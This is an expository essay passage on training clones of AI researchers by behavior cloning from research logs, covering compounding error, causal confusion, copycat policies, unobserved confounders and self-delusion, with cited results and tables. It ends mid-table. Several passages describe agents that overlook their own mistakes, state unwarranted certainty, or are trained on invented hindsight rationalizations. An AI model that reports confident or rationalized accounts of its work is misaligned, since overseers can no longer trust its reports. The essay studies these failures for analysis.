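### When the model cannot match the demonstrator

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this condition, error can again grow with the number of steps. The paper compares two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the sequences they produce, which is 0 when both policies give every sequence the same probability. If the best policy the model can represent is at a distance of 0.01 from the demonstrator, training with log loss can still select a policy whose distance is on the order of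 0.01 times the number of steps, or about 0.4 for 40 steps. Each token a language model writes is a step, so a project of 40 decisions has 2,000 steps if the clone writes out each decision in 50 tokens.

A better loss function would not remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums a separate term for each step, including those that methods like DAgger use, can multiply the mismatch by a factor on the order of T, the number of steps. One method avoids this factor but requires an impractical amount of computation. For one simple class of models, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can avoid the dependence on T.

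These are worst cases, and the kind of mismatch matters. Foster and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the available policies are close to the demonstrator under a stricter measure that heavily penalizes a policy for giving very low probability to something the demonstrator does. A clone that treats all four moves at step 20,000 as possible is safer in this respect than one that has ruled out inspecting the data.

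Robotics has a more severe version of compounding error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, a simple clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. Robots can sometimes avoid this by committing to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy along with more varied demonstrations. Exponential error growth is less worrying for research, where most choices are between distinct options and even a learning rate usually appears in the log as one of a few round numbers.

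Language models can become less accurate when their earlier answers contain errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to the total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then changed the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

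Sinha and colleagues suspect that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. If they are right, a clone's errors could compound even in familiar situations. Any large collection of research logs includes careless projects. After two careless mistakes, a clone's history would look like one of those projects, so the most accurate prediction would be another careless step. More logs would not fix this, because the prediction would already be correct. A clone that reasons before each decision might avoid the problem, but a test of addition is not enough to show that it would.

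### Which mistakes get repaired

The difference between 7.2 decisions and 0.4 depends entirely on whether mistakes are repaired, and many research mistakes are easy to undo. If a clone responds to the jump by changing the seed but keeps the data in the same order, the loss will probably jump again at step 20,000. The rerun wastes computing time, but the second jump is evidence that the data is the cause. Researchers can also revert code and restore checkpoints, as the PaLM team did after its spikes.

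Other mistakes are permanent. Nobody can recover a spent budget or a missed deadline, and a test set is no longer a fair test once a researcher has used it to choose settings. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that when an AI agent changes its mind, the effects of its earlier actions on its environment remain. The paper's method returns the agent to an earlier state and lets it keep a summary of what it learned. Research projects can have the opposite problem, where a researcher restores an earlier version of the code but leaves a false conclusion in the notes.

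An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected command, but they struggled when no error message prompted them to act. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed runs on software and computer-use tasks, the final step looked correct. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested a small model on tasks with many tool calls and found that it later recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps.

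None of these agents was a clone of a researcher, so the figures are only a rough guide. Research mistakes often cause no visible error. A baseline with a badly chosen learning rate still produces a result, which makes the new method look good by comparison. Similarly, nothing crashed when one of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied concluded that its problem had no solution.

The table extends the earlier calculation to a clone that repairs some of its errors immediately and never repairs the others. The error rate is again 1%.

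| Share of errors repaired at once | Expected decisions off course, out of 40 | Expected decisions off course, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| One in seven | 6.4 | 22.5 |
| Four in five | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| All | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A clone that repaired one error in seven would do almost as badly as one that repaired none. Even if it repaired four in five, the errors it missed would cause more than four-fifths of the loss. Skill at questioning its earlier conclusions could therefore matter more for a clone than a modest reduction in its error rate.

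Errors can also be repaired late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording where each error in a run entered, how it spread and whether anything later contradicted it. In the example of the mistaken note, the loss would jump when the next training run reached the corrupted file, despite the lower learning rate. That would contradict the note, and a clone with good judgment would then doubt it.

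### Detours in the log

Whether a clone learns to repair mistakes depends on the records it is trained on. Papers mostly present the path that worked, so a model trained only on papers would see few examples of recovery. Raw logs also contain failed runs and what the researchers did about them. For example, a full log of the Marin team's attempts to stop its loss spikes would show a clone what to do after a plausible fix has failed. DAgger has to get that kind of example by querying an expert. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly prove that in continuous control, even simple cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations are varied enough.

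A clone's mistakes may not always lead to situations missing from its training data, because researchers make many mistakes too, and a large collection of logs would cover the common ones. The logs would not cover mistakes that only a model makes, such as citing a result from an experiment that never ran. They would also be much less useful if teams deleted their abandoned branches.

However, cloning a detour trains the model to predict the mistake as well as the recovery. Lauffer and colleagues avoided this by keeping the clone's earlier turns in the history but training only on the turns after the demonstrator took over. The larger of their two models improved from solving 31.2% of tasks to 40% with this precaution, but only to 31.8% without it. The precaution made no difference for the smaller model.

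The same approach could work for research logs. A clone could see a researcher's wasted week in the history and learn only from how she recovered. But Lauffer and colleagues knew which turns to leave out because they knew which model had written each one. In a research log, the same person makes the mistake and recovers from it, so someone with good judgment would have to identify which steps belong to the mistake and which to the recovery.

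## Copying what accompanies a choice instead of its cause

Even if every choice in a log were good, a clone could learn to predict those choices from events that accompany them in the data but did not cause them. This mistake, called causal confusion, can happen because some of those events predict a choice as well as its cause does. It can happen even when the log contains everything the researcher used, because the log doesn't mark which parts mattered to her.

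*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes p(a | x), the probability that the expert takes action *a* when *x* is present, from p(a | do(x)), the probability that she would take it if someone intervened to set *x*. Behavior cloning estimates the first. The two can differ greatly if the action causes *x*, or if something else causes both.

### More information, worse driving

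*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B's input is the same, but with the dashboard covered. Model A reaches a low training loss by predicting braking from the light. On the road it drives badly, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes. Model B drives well with less information because it has to rely on things like pedestrians.

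They then tested the idea on five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. For each task they trained two clones with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but one could also see the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both clones predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones that couldn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

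De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's published results on driving in a realistic video game. A clone given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when driving, it went about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The usual way to compare two clones of researchers would be to hold back some logs and measure how well each clone predicts them. In these experiments, the worse clone would sometimes have scored higher on that test.

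### A viewer that opens before every inspection

Suppose the log of the jump at step 20,000 is complete this time and includes the warning about the file, which the colleague posted in the project chat. When the researcher decides to look at the data, she opens a data viewer, and the computing cluster automatically records a new job. A minute later she writes "inspected the data". The people preparing the training set treat her written entries as the actions to predict and everything else, including the viewer job, as history. Every recorded inspection therefore comes just after a viewer job.

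Suppose a clone only has to predict whether she inspects the data or does something else. A clone that relies on the warning and the shape of the loss curve might give her actual choice a probability of 0.8 on average, for a loss of about 0.22 per decision. A clone that relies on the viewer could give "inspect" a probability of 0.99 when the viewer is open and 0.01 when it is closed, for a loss of about 0.01. Training will therefore favor relying on the viewer, and the clone that does so will also score better on held-out logs from the same lab.

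Now the second clone runs a project by itself. The loss jumps and a warning appears in the chat, but the viewer is closed because nobody has decided to open it, so the clone gives inspection a probability of 1%. The same happens at each later jump, so a clone that was 99% accurate on held-out logs almost never starts an inspection.

This mistake is easy to fix by treating opening the viewer as one of the researcher's actions, so that the clone has to predict it from what came earlier. But a log can contain many smaller traces of a decision already made, such as a copied file path or a reserved GPU, and it would be hard to find them all. A language model would start with some information about what data viewers are for, which might weaken the shortcut, but the loss would still reward using it.

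### Habits, machines and deadlines

Other things that accompany a choice come before it and look more like reasons. Suppose a researcher mostly works with small datasets, so she nearly always adds measures that stop a model from memorizing its training examples. Her name in the log then predicts those measures about as well as the size of the dataset does. A clone that relies on her name will recommend them for a huge dataset too. The models tested on TASTE used a similar cue when they judged proposals by which techniques a researcher tended to prefer.

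A clone can also learn the wrong reason for a choice that equipment forced. If a speech-recognition lab has GPUs with little memory, its researchers will train with small batches. The log lists the hardware, but the project's topic predicts the small batches equally well. A clone that associates small batches with speech recognition will keep using them on a machine with ten times the memory.

A deadline can either accompany a researcher's choice or cause it. Researchers often run ablations once their main result has held up, which tends to happen in the weeks before a conference deadline. A clone that relies on the date might run ablations on a result that has not held up. But when a researcher skips a second seed because the paper is due tomorrow, the deadline is the cause, and a clone that learns this is not causally confused. Removing causal confusion would make a clone rely on the actual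 causes of the researcher's choices, including those that had nothing to do with good research.

### The copycat problem

Of the things that accompany a choice, the demonstrator's previous action has caused the most trouble in practice. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who brakes continuously at a red light, then accelerates when it turns green. A policy that repeats her last action is right at every moment except the one when the light changes. It will do very well on recordings of other drivers, but if it controls the car, it will stay stopped after the light turns green.

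They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the clone can easily work out past actions from its input. In the closely related inertia problem, a clone that sees the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, quotes a 2006 warning by Muller and colleagues that a robot trained to steer from several video frames at once would learn to keep turning at its current rate and "would simply turn in circles."

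To check for copying, Wen and colleagues trained a separate small network to predict each action from the nine before it. They did this for six simulated robots, once with the demonstrator in control and once with a clone. The clone's actions were easier to predict for all six robots. For the hopping robot, the error in predicting the clone's actions was about an eighth of the error in predicting the demonstrator's. Clones whose actions were more predictable tended to earn lower rewards, and some clones of a running robot never started moving.

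A copycat could score well on a research log. If a project consists of 12 sweep runs, then 8 ablations, then 20 evaluation runs, the rule "do the same kind of thing as last time" correctly predicts 37 of the 39 steps after the first, or 95%. It misses the decisions to end the sweep and to end the ablations, which may be the only two steps in the log that took much thought. A clone that had learned this rule would run the sweep until the budget was gone. A better test would separately score the steps where the researcher changed course, and the rule would get 0 out of 2 on those.

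Research logs seem to meet both of Wen and colleagues' conditions. Neighboring steps are often similar, and the log explicitly records the earlier ones, which Gong and colleagues also gave their model as input. The agents that Lim and colleagues studied rarely changed strategy, much as a copycat would. But this could have other causes, such as a strong preference for one method from earlier training.

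Once a clone chooses the experiments, it also starts copying itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues show in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that a clone treats its own past actions as though they came from the expert. An expert who has run eleven experiments of the same kind probably had a reason, so it is sensible to predict a twelfth. The clone makes the same prediction after running the eleven itself, even though its own choices are no evidence that the approach is any good.

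### Finding the cause by intervening

De Haan and colleagues address this problem by testing which inputs matter. They split the input into *n* separate variables. Each may or may not cause the expert's actions, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They then train a single network, hiding a random set of variables in each example and marking which ones are hidden. This lets the network act as any of 2ⁿ policies, each using a different set of inputs.

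The last step is to choose among those policies. One way is to run them, record the total reward of each attempt, and estimate from the results how much each variable helps. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. The other way is to find the situations where the policies' actions differ most and ask the expert what she would do there. On the same two tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for hill-climbing and tens of thousands for hopping to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert didn't help on the Atari games.

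With ten kinds of log entry, there would be 1,024 sets of possible causes. Letting the policies act would mean running and scoring dozens of research projects, which behavior cloning was supposed to avoid. Questioning our researcher would take much less work, because someone could edit the log instead of running new projects. She could look at one version with a jump in the loss, a warning and a closed viewer, and another with a smooth loss curve and an open viewer, and say in which case she would inspect the data. Her answers would largely rule out the viewer as the cause, although what she says she would do may differ from what she does under pressure.

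The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither rewards nor extra questions to the expert, but it requires starting demonstrations from randomly chosen states. For each feature the clone can see, the method checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and the expert's next few actions. If not, it hides the feature. On two simulated control tasks, each with a marker that revealed the previous action, this substantially improved on plain cloning and performed nearly as well as hiding the marker by hand. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough demonstrations, the method will not hide a true cause of the expert's actions.

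A lab could do something similar by randomly assigning machines and start dates to new projects. Equipment and deadlines would then no longer be correlated with particular topics or researchers. The assignment has to happen before the work begins, so it can't remove the correlations from existing logs.

### What a fixed archive allows

Analyzing the archive more carefully may not reveal the causes. A standard statistical test checks whether a variable still helps predict the action once everything that happened just before is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on the hill-climbing task, which had two true causes and one nuisance variable, the previous action. By themselves, the causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.65. After accounting for the previous state and action, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027,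 so none of the three appeared to be a cause, even though two were. The car's position follows from its previous position and the driver's previous action, so it adds almost no new information once those are known.

The same test would make the opposite error with the data viewer by identifying it as a cause. The viewer opens because the researcher has made a decision she hasn't yet written down, so its opening predicts her next entry far better than anything earlier in the log does.

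An archive is more useful to someone who already has a good idea of which information in it is misleading, since the simplest remedy is to remove that information. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, worked with a large robot model that placed a pad on a target in 57.5% of simulated attempts. They added a small module that learned corrections from the moments when a human took over. When this module also received the large model's intended action as input, success fell to 40%. Without that input, success rose to 95%. They prove that with the extra input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the whole task from scratch, however much data is available.

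Removing the viewer from a research log would be just as simple. Past decisions are harder to handle, because a clone without access to them may repeat an experiment that has already failed. Wen and colleagues found a compromise that needs only recorded demonstrations. Their clone first compresses its input into a summary. They train a second network to predict the previous action from this summary and the next action, and they train the clone to make that prediction difficult. Because the second network already has the next action, removing information the two actions share wouldn't make its prediction harder, so the clone only has to discard what is specific to the previous action. They also penalize the clone for keeping more information in the summary than it needs.

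The full method raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296 and the hopping robot's from 293 to 1,086, against 1,780 for the expert. It barely helped a humanoid robot. Held-out prediction error can be misleading. On the hopping task, a version without the penalty had over ten times the prediction error of the plain clone but earned more than twice the reward. Swamy and colleagues caution that remedies like this lack strong guarantees. They prove that a clone needs to interact with its environment to reliably avoid getting stuck on its own past actions.

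*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) guarantees that this error can be corrected exactly if the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, is known. No one has such a graph for research decisions, and drawing one would require much of the judgment the clone was supposed to learn.

Logs from varied demonstrators can also help, because a cue that works in one lab may fail in another. The benefit depends on how the labs differ. Suppose our researcher works in lab A, where the viewer opens only before an inspection. In lab B, the viewer opens automatically after every jump. In lab C, researchers print the data in a terminal and never use the viewer. Each lab has recorded 100 jumps and 40 inspections.

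| Training logs | Inspections when the viewer was open | Inspections when the viewer was closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| Labs A and B | 80 of 140 | 0 of 60 |
| Labs A and C | 40 of 40 | 40 of 160 |

Adding lab B's logs teaches the clone that an open viewer is not enough reason to inspect. But its training data still has no inspections with the viewer closed, so it still won't start one. Only lab C's logs include such inspections. To predict which of the 160 jumps with a closed viewer led to an inspection, the clone has to use the warnings and the loss curves.

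Even then, it could learn to tell the labs apart by their file names and keep using the viewer as a cue in logs that look like lab A's. Whoever assembles the training data may have to remove signs of where each log came from, or rebalance the logs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement mostly occurred with one background color. One method traced the robot's failures to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the demonstrations were rebalanced, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

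### Is this really about causes?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes the causal explanation of the failures in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The clone in those experiments could see every relevant variable, including the previous action. The paper argues that p(a | x) and p(a | do(x)) are the same when *x* is the full situation, so a sufficiently flexible clone with unlimited data covering every situation would learn the right policy. It attributes the failures to limited data or limited models, made worse because the clone's actions feed back into its inputs. On this view, the copycat problem is a form of covariate shift.

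They also question how common the problem is. On seven standard control tasks, a plain clone trained on 25 demonstrations performed within the expert's margin of error in nearly every case. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results, and got reasonable results with better training and different models.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three groups. In easy ones, the clone can represent the expert's policy exactly, and more data is enough. In hard ones, it can't, and its mistakes lead to situations the expert never visits, so it has to ask her what to do. In between, the clone is imperfect but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. Let C be the largest factor by which the clone visits any situation more often than the expert does. The extra cost of plain cloning is then at most

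min(T × C × u × ε, T²ε)

where T, u and ε are the number of decisions, the cost of one wrong decision and the error rate, as before. With 40 decisions, a 1% error rate, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 2 instead of 16. To do better, they give more weight to demonstrations of situations that the clone visits often. This requires a simulator to find out which ones those are, and for research, the nearest thing to a simulator is letting the clone run real projects.

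The copycat in the sweep example may belong to the middle group. Researchers do end their sweeps, so the logs show what they had seen when they stopped, and more logs would contain more of those moments. The viewer is a hard case because the clone will face a warning with the viewer closed, and lab A's logs never show that combination at the moments the clone learned from. Even many more logs from lab A would not change this. The mathematical claim that cloning eventually succeeds doesn't apply here, because it requires data on every situation.

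Whether the viewer problem counts as causal confusion or covariate shift matters less for research logs than it first seems, because either way, fixing it takes logs from elsewhere, questions to the researcher, or someone who knows to remove the viewer. Spencer and colleagues also accept that there is a real causal problem when the expert acted on information the clone doesn't have.

### Evidence from newer models

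Some newer robot models have the opposite fault of relying too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) predicted each action from the one before, then divided the prediction error for the expert's actions by the error for the clone's. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. Older clones scored above 1, but diffusion policies, a newer kind that generates actions by gradually removing noise, scored far below 1. Training them to reproduce past actions as well as predict future ones improved their performance. The same ratio could be an easy check on a clone of researchers, if someone first sorted the clone's decisions and the researchers' decisions into types.

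Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute the problem to demonstrations covering only a tiny part of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with length. In one task, the clone had to enter a password on buttons that moved between attempts, which required tracking how many had been pressed. They trained the clone to predict that number explicitly. Its predictions improved on held-out demonstrations, but on its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Showing the clone only a few key moments, such as each button press, worked better.

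A research clone could similarly receive a short list of results and decisions instead of the whole log, and archived logs are enough to make that list. But a person had to specify what counted as a key moment in each robot task, and in research it is often unclear until much later which result was important.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often did little harm, given a suitable architecture and enough demonstrations. When longer histories did hurt performance, the harm shrank as they added data. They also succeeded with plain long histories on a version of a task where Sobol Mark and colleagues had reported failure, though the robots and surroundings differed. They add that nobody has yet rigorously established how much causal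 confusion affects diffusion policies.

In November 2026, Guo and colleagues called this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", because each case has so far needed its own fix or an expert to consult. This evidence all comes from robots, games and driving, and a language model that can reason about why a researcher acted may make these mistakes less often. But if the robot results carry over, research logs are risky training data, because Agarwal and colleagues saw the most damage when histories were long and demonstrations were few, and a research project can take months to produce a single log.

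## Reasons that the log does not contain

In the example of causal confusion, the clone relied on the data viewer when it could have relied on the colleague's warning, which was in the project chat. If the colleague had given the warning in a corridor instead, the log would not contain it, and the clone could not have learned to rely on it. The warning would then be a hidden reason, meaning information that influenced the demonstrator but is absent from the log. Statisticians call a hidden reason an unobserved confounder if it is also related to how the choice turns out.

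### Removing a file on a coin flip

In this variant of the jump at step 20,000, the researcher's response depends entirely on whether a colleague warned her about a file, and nobody recorded the warnings. The logs contain 100 jumps with similar loss curves. Before 50 of them, the colleague told her that a particular file was corrupted. The colleague was always right, so the researcher removed the file without checking it and restarted the run. Before the other 50, there was no warning and the file was sound, and she kept it and lowered the learning rate.

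The best possible clone gives each move a probability of 0.5. In 100 new jumps of the same kind, it removes about 50 files, half of them sound, and keeps about 50, half of them corrupted. It is right half the time, while the researcher always was. More logs would not help, because 0.5 is already the correct frequency for each move.

The clone needs to open the file and look, but the researcher never does this in these logs because her colleague's warning, or the lack of one, made it unnecessary. A well-informed demonstrator skips steps that an uninformed one would need, and a clone learns to skip them too.

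### When copying still works

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes the same problem on a highway. A drone filming traffic from above records speeds and positions but can't capture the tail lights that drivers respond to. In a simple version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1, but a clone that exactly reproduces the recorded probabilities of her actions earns 0.5 on average.

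They also prove when copying is safe. Their test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, but without the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the result comes from something other than the action's effects, such as a shared cause. The clone must be able to see a set of things that blocks every such connection, so that anyone who knows those things learns nothing more about the result from the action. If there is such a set, a clone that copies the demonstrator's probabilities given exactly that set will get the same distribution of results as she does. If there isn't, the diagram cannot guarantee this for any policy learned from the records.

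The diagram for the corrupted file is small:

```
state of the file ───→ warning ───→ removes the file
        │                                  │
        └───────────→  result  ←───────────┘
```

The state of the file affects the result, and it also affects the removal through the warning, so a path still connects the removal to the result after we erase the arrow from one to the other. The clone's input includes neither the warning nor the state of the file, so conditioning on that input cannot block the path. Recording the warning would be enough to fix this, because among cases with the same warning, her choice carries no further information about the file.

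Many hidden reasons are harmless by this test. If she chose between two equally good plotting libraries because of a course she once took, the course is connected to the result only through her choice. A clone that used each library as often as she did would do just as well, even without any record of the course.

As in the driving experiments, extra information can do harm, but in another highway example from Zhang and colleagues, even unlimited data would not fix the problem. The clone could see the braking of a car in the next lane, which depended partly on the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. A clone that ignored this car almost exactly matched the driver's distribution of rewards, at a distance of 0.0018, while a clone that used everything it could see was much further away, at 0.2937.

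When the condition fails, copying is sometimes still possible if the action affects the result only through a quantity recorded in the log, such as a validation score that captured everything the researcher cared about. The clone can then look for a policy that gives this quantity the same distribution as in her records. This would not help the clone with the corrupted file, because any policy that doesn't depend on the state of the file is right only half the time.

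*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* later extends these ideas to long tasks. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, while the clone has only a compass that the wind disturbs. A clone that used the correct variables reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium maze and 71.2% in a large one. With a humanoid robot and an even longer route, it reached 30.8%. So errors still compound even when the clone uses the correct variables. Two methods that also let the learner practice in the maze averaged about 90% across all the tasks. Nobody has the causal graph that these methods would need for research, and the learner would also have to practice on real projects.

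Other methods use an instrument, a variable that influences what the clone sees, is independent of the hidden cause, and affects the action only through what the clone sees. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a situation from before the hidden influence began as the instrument, and a statistical test to determine how far back to go. If a supervisor's advice shaped a project from its first day, the log has no earlier situation to use.

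The kind of hidden influence also matters. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes information that only the expert had from noise that neither the expert nor the clone could see. Removing noise, such as the effect of a gust of wind on a pilot's recorded movements, gives a better picture of the pilot's skill. But if a researcher made a good decision because of a correct warning that the log omits, removing the warning's effect would discard what made the decision good.

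### A choice mistaken for evidence

In the logs, the researcher removed only corrupted files, and after each removal noted that the file had caused the jump and moved on to other work. The clone removes files at random, so the chance that a removed file was corrupted is still one half. But once its history contains a removal, the clone follows the pattern in the logs. It writes that it has found the cause and continues as if this were certain.

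Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happens next. For someone watching the expert, the correct way to update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor belongs there because the expert knew θ, so her action is evidence about it. The clone chose without knowing θ, so for its own actions the factor has to go:

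P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

A clone learns the first formula and also applies it to its own actions, as the clone did when it ran a twelfth experiment because it had already run eleven.

The difference matters most when new evidence arrives. Suppose the loss jumps again after the restart, which happens 10% of the time if the removed file was the cause and 80% of the time if something else was. Starting from one half, the probability that the file was the cause should fall to about 11%. A clone that starts from certainty doesn't change its estimate. If one in twenty of the removed files in the logs had been sound, the clone would start at 95% and fall only to about 70%, so it would still rate the file as the more likely cause.

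Ortega and colleagues show this with a gambling problem. One of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Each time she picks an arm, the odds that it is the best, compared with any other arm, go up by a factor of 6. When an arm fails to pay, those odds fall to a third. A clone that treats its own picks as hers therefore becomes more confident that an arm is the best after trying it and winning nothing, because it multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3, or 2. In two of three twenty-round runs, such a clone settled on a wrong arm. When the calculation left out the factor of 6 for the clone's own picks, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

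Swamy and colleagues studied a similar problem in which the learner gets noisy feedback on whether it picked the right arm. In some settings, the clone was still repeating its random first choice after 2,000 rounds, so it was right in only about a fifth of attempts. A slight change in the noise could determine whether this happened. They calculated the clone's choices exactly, so a lack of training data did not cause the failure. Clones succeeded in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because each of her choices then revealed less about which arm was right. If researchers' choices are similarly error-prone, their clones may be less prone to self-delusion than clones of a flawless expert.

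Ortega and colleagues propose letting the clone act while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what she would have done. This resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger becomes less useful as the clone gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion persists however well the clone predicts her. They consider the problem open when only an archive of logs is available. Once the clone makes a move that the researcher didn't, her log no longer shows what would happen next. Another log that starts with the clone's move may come from a project with a different hidden reason, so even an archive containing every possible sequence of events would have this problem.

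The effect is small when later observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. If the restart printed an error listing the damaged files, the clone's mistaken certainty would hardly matter. Ortega and colleagues expect many fields to be like this. In research, later observations often don't settle the question so quickly, because a run can improve or fail for several reasons at once. The effect may also be smaller for a model that reasons before acting, since it might check its history for evidence that the file was corrupted and find none.

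### Writing the reasons down

Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". The obvious remedy is to record those reasons, but the result depends on where they appear in the training data. If the colleague's message is part of the history, the clone learns to remove a file after such a message. If the log instead contains the researcher's thought, "a colleague told me this file is corrupted", and the clone is trained to write such thoughts, it will write that sentence after half of all jumps, whether or not it has received a message.

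Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tested the idea of copying thoughts together with actions. Their agent moves through a simulated grid of rooms on missions such as opening a door or fetching a ball. One part of the model writes a thought, and another chooses an action given that thought. The loss adds a term for the thoughts to the usual behavior cloning loss:

L = − Σ [ 2 log π(thought | history) + log π(action | history, thought) ]

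Hu and Clune collected a million demonstrations from a hand-written program that solves the missions, and translated the program's internal state at each step into a phrase such as "open red door to explore". Thought cloning learned faster than behavior cloning and ended with a higher success rate. Its advantage grew on missions that were less like the training ones. An almost identical network trained without the thoughts did worse, so the model's extra size does not explain the gain.

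Errors also compounded in the agent's thoughts. An early version saw only correct thoughts in training, and in tests it kept switching between wrong plans because it had never practiced recovering from one. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the program's thoughts with the agent's own during training. When they supplied the program's thoughts during tests, the agent succeeded almost every time, so its remaining weakness was in generating the right thoughts.

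This is close to a best case for recorded reasons, because the phrases came from the internal state that determined the program's moves. A researcher's notes may give reasons that did not determine the researcher's decisions. Hu and Clune warn that an agent trained on human thoughts could inherit "false yet persuasive rationalizations".

### Actual, remembered and invented reasons

Training data could contain three kinds of explanation for why the researcher removed the file. Before removing it, she might type "a colleague says this file is corrupted", which is her actual reason. Months later, she might write in a paper that she removed the file because the jump coincided with it. This is a rationalization, even if she sincerely remembers it that way. Or an annotator who has only the log might write, "A sudden jump in a stable run suggests bad data, so I should remove the file."

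Comparing cases can show that the last two explanations are not her real reason. In the 50 cases where she kept the file, the run was just as stable and the jump just as sudden, so either reason would have led her to remove the file then too. An annotator who explains one case at a time won't notice this. In the cases where she kept the file, the annotator sees that she lowered the learning rate and writes an equally convincing argument for that. A clone trained on these explanations learns a good argument for each action but still chooses between the actions at random.

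Developers of AI agents nonetheless widely use invented reasons. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to explain every step of a finished robot task. Each explanation must take the form "I need to do XYZ, hence I should choose this action", and not the reverse order, which would reveal that the action came first. *EvoCUA* (2026) calls its version "Hindsight Reasoning Generation". For *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of recordings of people working on computers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an average of 194 words of reasoning per step.

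Researchers add the missing reasons because training on them improves a model's performance. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 27,000 recordings of people using computers, with no reasons given for the actions, and it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in a standard test. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasons for each step, and found that these were an important source of their later gains. Their best model completed 45%, but it was also much larger, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

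In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison. They took recordings of AI agents that included the agents' original reasoning, hid that reasoning, and trained a model to reconstruct it from the history and the action taken. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the recordings with different versions of the reasoning and tested it on command-line tasks.

| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks solved |
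|---|---|
| No further training | 18.4% |
| None | 3.3% |
| Original | 28.5% |
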